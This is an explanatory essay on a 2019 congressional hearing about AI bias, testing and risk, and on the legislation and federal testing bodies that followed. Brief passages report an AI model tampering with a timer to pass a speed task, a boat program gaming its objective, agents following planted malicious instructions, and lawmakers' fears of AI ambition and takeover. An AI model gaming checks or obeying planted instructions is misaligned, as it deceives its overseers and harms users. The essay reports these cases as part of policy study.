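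### Clark's proposals and their limits

Clark asked the government to bring universities and companies together to create shared assessment tools, such as algorithmic impact assessments and labels describing widely used datasets. He wanted an agency, possibly NIST, to test AI systems regularly and tell the public what they did well, what they did badly and "who they're failing". He also wanted more money for research combining computer science with law, social science, philosophy and security. He complained that some people's idea of an interdisciplinary team was 20 computer scientists and one lawyer. OpenAI itself had only recently hired its first social scientist. Interdisciplinary research was the least controversial request, and Anderson reports wide agreement on it in the committee.

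University researchers had already built many test datasets, and Clark suggested combining them into a "bias test suite". For speech recognition, an agency might record 1,000 speakers from each of ten accent groups and have people transcribe the recordings. It would run each company's software on the recordings, publish the share of wrong words for each group, and repeat the test as companies updated their products. If one product got 5 per cent of words wrong for speakers from Ohio and 25 per cent for speakers who had grown up in Vietnam, a hospital choosing software for its phone line could see the difference before buying.

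NIST already tested face recognition in roughly this way. Companies submitted software, and the agency ran it on photographs the companies had not seen, so they could not tune their products to the answers. But participation was voluntary, and Amazon's software was not in the large study of December 2019. NIST can publish a bad result, but it can't fine the company or stop a police department from buying the product. A test also can't determine how large a gap in accuracy between groups is acceptable, or whether anyone should use the system. Whittaker told the committee that even perfectly accurate software could do harm if it tracked vulnerable people.

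Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, asked how to make developers care about safety when buyers might not notice the benefit. Clark answered that technologists love competing, and imagined a contest to build the least biased system. Publicity had prompted Microsoft and IBM to act after Buolamwini's first audit, but it works less well if customers don't ask about test results. Government agencies could put pressure on developers by refusing to buy untested products. Clark asked only that federal agencies be more open about the AI they bought. After two years of collecting such information for the AI Index, he found that the main sources were sellers' press releases, news reports and leaks.

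McNerney asked whether the three proposals would bring a broader set of values into AI. Clark called them "necessary but not sufficient", and said he suspected there were other measures but had none to suggest. In his written statement, he partly blamed companies for recommendation systems that lead people to extremist videos, because they had not studied the effects on users closely enough. He asked for no binding rules on companies, only more frequent talks with government and universities, and "playbooks" to help developers avoid mistakes. He added that companies were cautious with officials because they feared that a misunderstanding would lead to bad policy. He did not mention GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI was then releasing in stages because of concern about misuse, a decision in which no public authority had a say.

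There is a good argument for measuring before regulating, since legislators can't set a sensible limit on errors until somebody knows how to count them. Clark expected government test suites to become "loose standards" that researchers could build on. But a long programme of measurement can also give Congress a reason to postpone rules, and Whittaker made the same complaint about ethics principles.

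### Tourassi's cancer project and neutral laboratories

A public test suite would not have worked for Tourassi's data, since nobody may publish patients' medical records. In the United States, every detected cancer case goes into a local registry. Registries that volunteered for the project shared their data with Oak Ridge, which kept it in a secure enclave, a protected computer system open only to Energy Department researchers with the proper training. The researchers worked inside the enclave to develop the software that reads pathology reports, which are doctors' written findings on tissue samples.

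By 2019 the software had processed millions of reports. Tourassi expected it to speed up national cancer statistics and help doctors find patients eligible for clinical trials. Registry staff would have more time for information the software could not yet extract, such as whether a cancer had come back. She wrote that its accuracy was high but gave no error rate, either overall or for different groups of patients, even though she recommended that developers check performance across subgroups after a system goes into use.

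She wanted the national laboratories to do such checks for others as an "honest broker". Agencies that knew a field would choose the measures, and the laboratories would test both datasets and algorithms on secure computers. The checks would continue throughout a system's life. Software can get worse without anyone changing it, for example when a hospital buys new scanners or begins to treat a different population.

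Oak Ridge's neutrality as a judge was open to question because it developed medical AI itself. Tourassi told the committee that the laboratories licensed technology to industry, so Oak Ridge might have had to assess competitors of its own software. She was also asking for a large role for her employer. She proposed a project to map people's genes, physical condition and surroundings throughout their lives, and estimated the federal cost at about $20 billion. She did not discuss a separate testing staff, which could reduce the conflict of interest.

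Tourassi's warning about medical research was well founded. When Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked for examples of AI's promise and risks, she said that many studies made AI look more promising than it was because they covered one medical centre and a small population. Software can learn a hospital's peculiarities instead of signs of disease, as John Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 with programs for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the programs did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals, and they could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Tourassi advised buyers to ask how many populations and states a tool had been tested in.

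Tourassi also came closer than Clark to asking for regulation, writing that medical AI would not prove its value beyond "anecdotal studies" unless accreditation bodies properly regulated its errors and biases. The Food and Drug Administration could already keep unsafe medical devices off the market, but most of the products Clark had in mind had no comparable regulator.

Tourassi's model for studying the social effects of AI was the Human Genome Project, which spent 3 to 5 per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. By her figure of $3.6 billion for the whole project, that is $108 million to $180 million. She said the ethics programme had changed how researchers, drug companies and medical workers handled genetic data. But in 1992 a House committee complained that the programme lacked a good way to turn research into policy, and Congress did not ban genetic discrimination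 by health insurers and employers until 2008. The programme also had its own budget and staff, so it was open to Johnson's objection that ethics should not be an add-on. Tourassi answered that it had begun in the project's earliest stages.

### The exchange on powerful AI

Don Beyer raised what he called "the Skynet question", after the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He had recently visited the New York Stock Exchange and found the floor nearly empty because algorithms did the trading. He asked what would happen when AI was running the rest of people's lives.

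Clark expected AI systems to become more capable and people to give them more autonomy. He wanted to start now on building institutions that would be "robust to really powerful AI systems", and to begin by measuring existing products. An agency that had tested ordinary software for years would already have staff and working methods when stronger systems arrived. He compared this to weather forecasting.

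Beyer then asked Buolamwini whether people should worry about AI becoming conscious without anyone intending it. She replied that this worry "sometimes misses the real-world issues of dumb AI", and returned to the pedestrian detectors that tended to miss children. She went further than her evidence when she linked badly trained systems to deaths, since the study of those detectors measured missed detections, not accidents. But her main point was about which dangers deserve attention. A committee has good reason to spend time on a danger that is already hurting people, and those people often have little influence. Beyer accepted that these harms mattered but still asked for one more recommendation, on how to protect people if machines did become sentient.

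Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, spent his whole turn on the longer-term danger, which he placed more than a decade away. He said the last time a new level of intelligence appeared, it went badly for the Neanderthals, and "we are the Neanderthal" now. He thought humanity's successor might be a computer or a genetically engineered animal. The animal would have a survival instinct, he said, whereas no computer yet cared if someone unplugged it. He asked what share of AI research went into detecting and preventing "self-awareness and ambition", but none of the witnesses gave a figure.

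Clark said OpenAI's safety team worked on the problem he had illustrated with the boat, that a computer may reach its objective in a way that harms people. Researchers were trying to address this by having systems learn human values. Sherman was not satisfied. He did not want to be replaced even by "a really nice new form of intelligence", and wanted a tool that did not try to affect the world.

Sherman also complained that Beyer's question had been dismissed. He said that cars should not hit children, but that the risk of this was no reason to ignore the larger danger. His logic was right, because a system's foolish mistakes today are poor evidence of what its successors will do. But his comparison with the Neanderthals doesn't show how a machine would come to compete with people, and he treated self-awareness and ambition almost as the same thing. The boat program pursued points relentlessly,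 though nobody supposes it was conscious. Clark's concern about badly chosen goals therefore applies whether or not machines ever have experiences.

Clark's answer addressed both sides' concerns, because the same institution could test pedestrian detectors now and stronger systems later. The tests would have to be different, since labelled photographs can reveal bias but not whether a system will get round its instructions. That problem reappeared in stronger models. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks. In one case, it tampered with the timer when asked to make a program run faster.

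Sherman recalled a prediction made to the committee in 2003 that by 2028 computers would pass the Turing test, which requires holding a conversation that people cannot distinguish from one with a human. Whittaker doubted that the test was valid, since it depends on how we define a human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that people who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked the program as the human 73 per cent of the time. The result supports Sherman's sense of how fast AI was advancing but does not show whether the program is self-aware.

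### The National AI Initiative Act

The House Science Committee's *Report of Activities of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2021) begins its legislative history of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act with the hearing of 26 June 2019. It then lists a September 2019 hearing on AI and work, followed by the bill's introduction on 12 March 2020.

This is evidence that the hearing was part of the preparation for the bill, but not that any witness was responsible for a particular clause. Baird had promised legislation before the witnesses spoke. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019), which Clark's written statement recommended because it would increase NIST's funding, had been introduced a month earlier. When Johnson and Lucas introduced their bill, Johnson thanked "the many stakeholders who advised us" (House Science Committee, 2020)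 without naming the hearing.

*The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership* (McLaughlin, 2020) reports that the bill would have provided nearly $6.5 billion over five years. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat who had questioned the witnesses about bias, got a version of it added to the annual defence bill (House Science Committee, 2020). Congress passed the defence bill over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021.

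Parts of the Act resemble what the witnesses had asked for. It supported research on the social effects of AI, and the Penn State Social Science Research Institute (2020) saw many opportunities in the bill for social and behavioural scientists. When Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about jobs at the hearing, Clark replied that nobody on the panel could give her a number and that the country needed a proper study. The House Science Committee's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) provided for a National Academies study of AI's effect on the workforce, which appeared in late 2024. The Act also required NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. BSA (2020), a software trade group, welcomed that provision. The Act did not require companies to submit their products for testing.

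NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. An organisation that follows it decides who is responsible for a system, works out whom the system could affect, measures the risks and then acts on them. A hospital, for example, would name someone to answer for its diagnostic software, list the kinds of patients the software might fail, test it on them and decide whether to keep using it. The framework is voluntary and each organisation decides how much risk to accept, so two hospitals could find the same error rate and reach opposite decisions. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 gives the framework some force by letting a company cite compliance as part of its defence. In July 2025 the Trump administration called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

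### The federal testing body and Clark's later views

In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST that was close to the institution Clark had described to Beyer. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking, software development and resistance to misuse. The tests covered dangerous abilities, not the unequal error rates that had been Clark's main example in 2019.

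The institute had no power to block a release, its agreements with companies were voluntary, and no law established it. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills, one of which would have established such a centre in law (Hendrix, 2024, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). That bill expired at the end of that Congress. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and instructed it to emphasise national security, voluntary standards and the assessment of foreign systems. In September 2025 the center reported that software agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

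Clark left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and helped to found Anthropic, which sells the Claude models. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should track the abilities and effects of AI systems directly instead of relying on companies for information. In July 2023 Clark told the UN Security Council that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone and needed ways to test systems for dangerous abilities and misuse.

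By 2025 he also supported binding rules. That September he backed a California law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though he said he would have preferred a federal standard. In an essay the next month, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", he returned to the example of the burning boat and argued that language models trained on imperfect goals posed the same problem. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded by accusing Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. Anthropic had a business that regulation could hurt, whereas Clark had told Congress in 2019 that his employer at the time did not.
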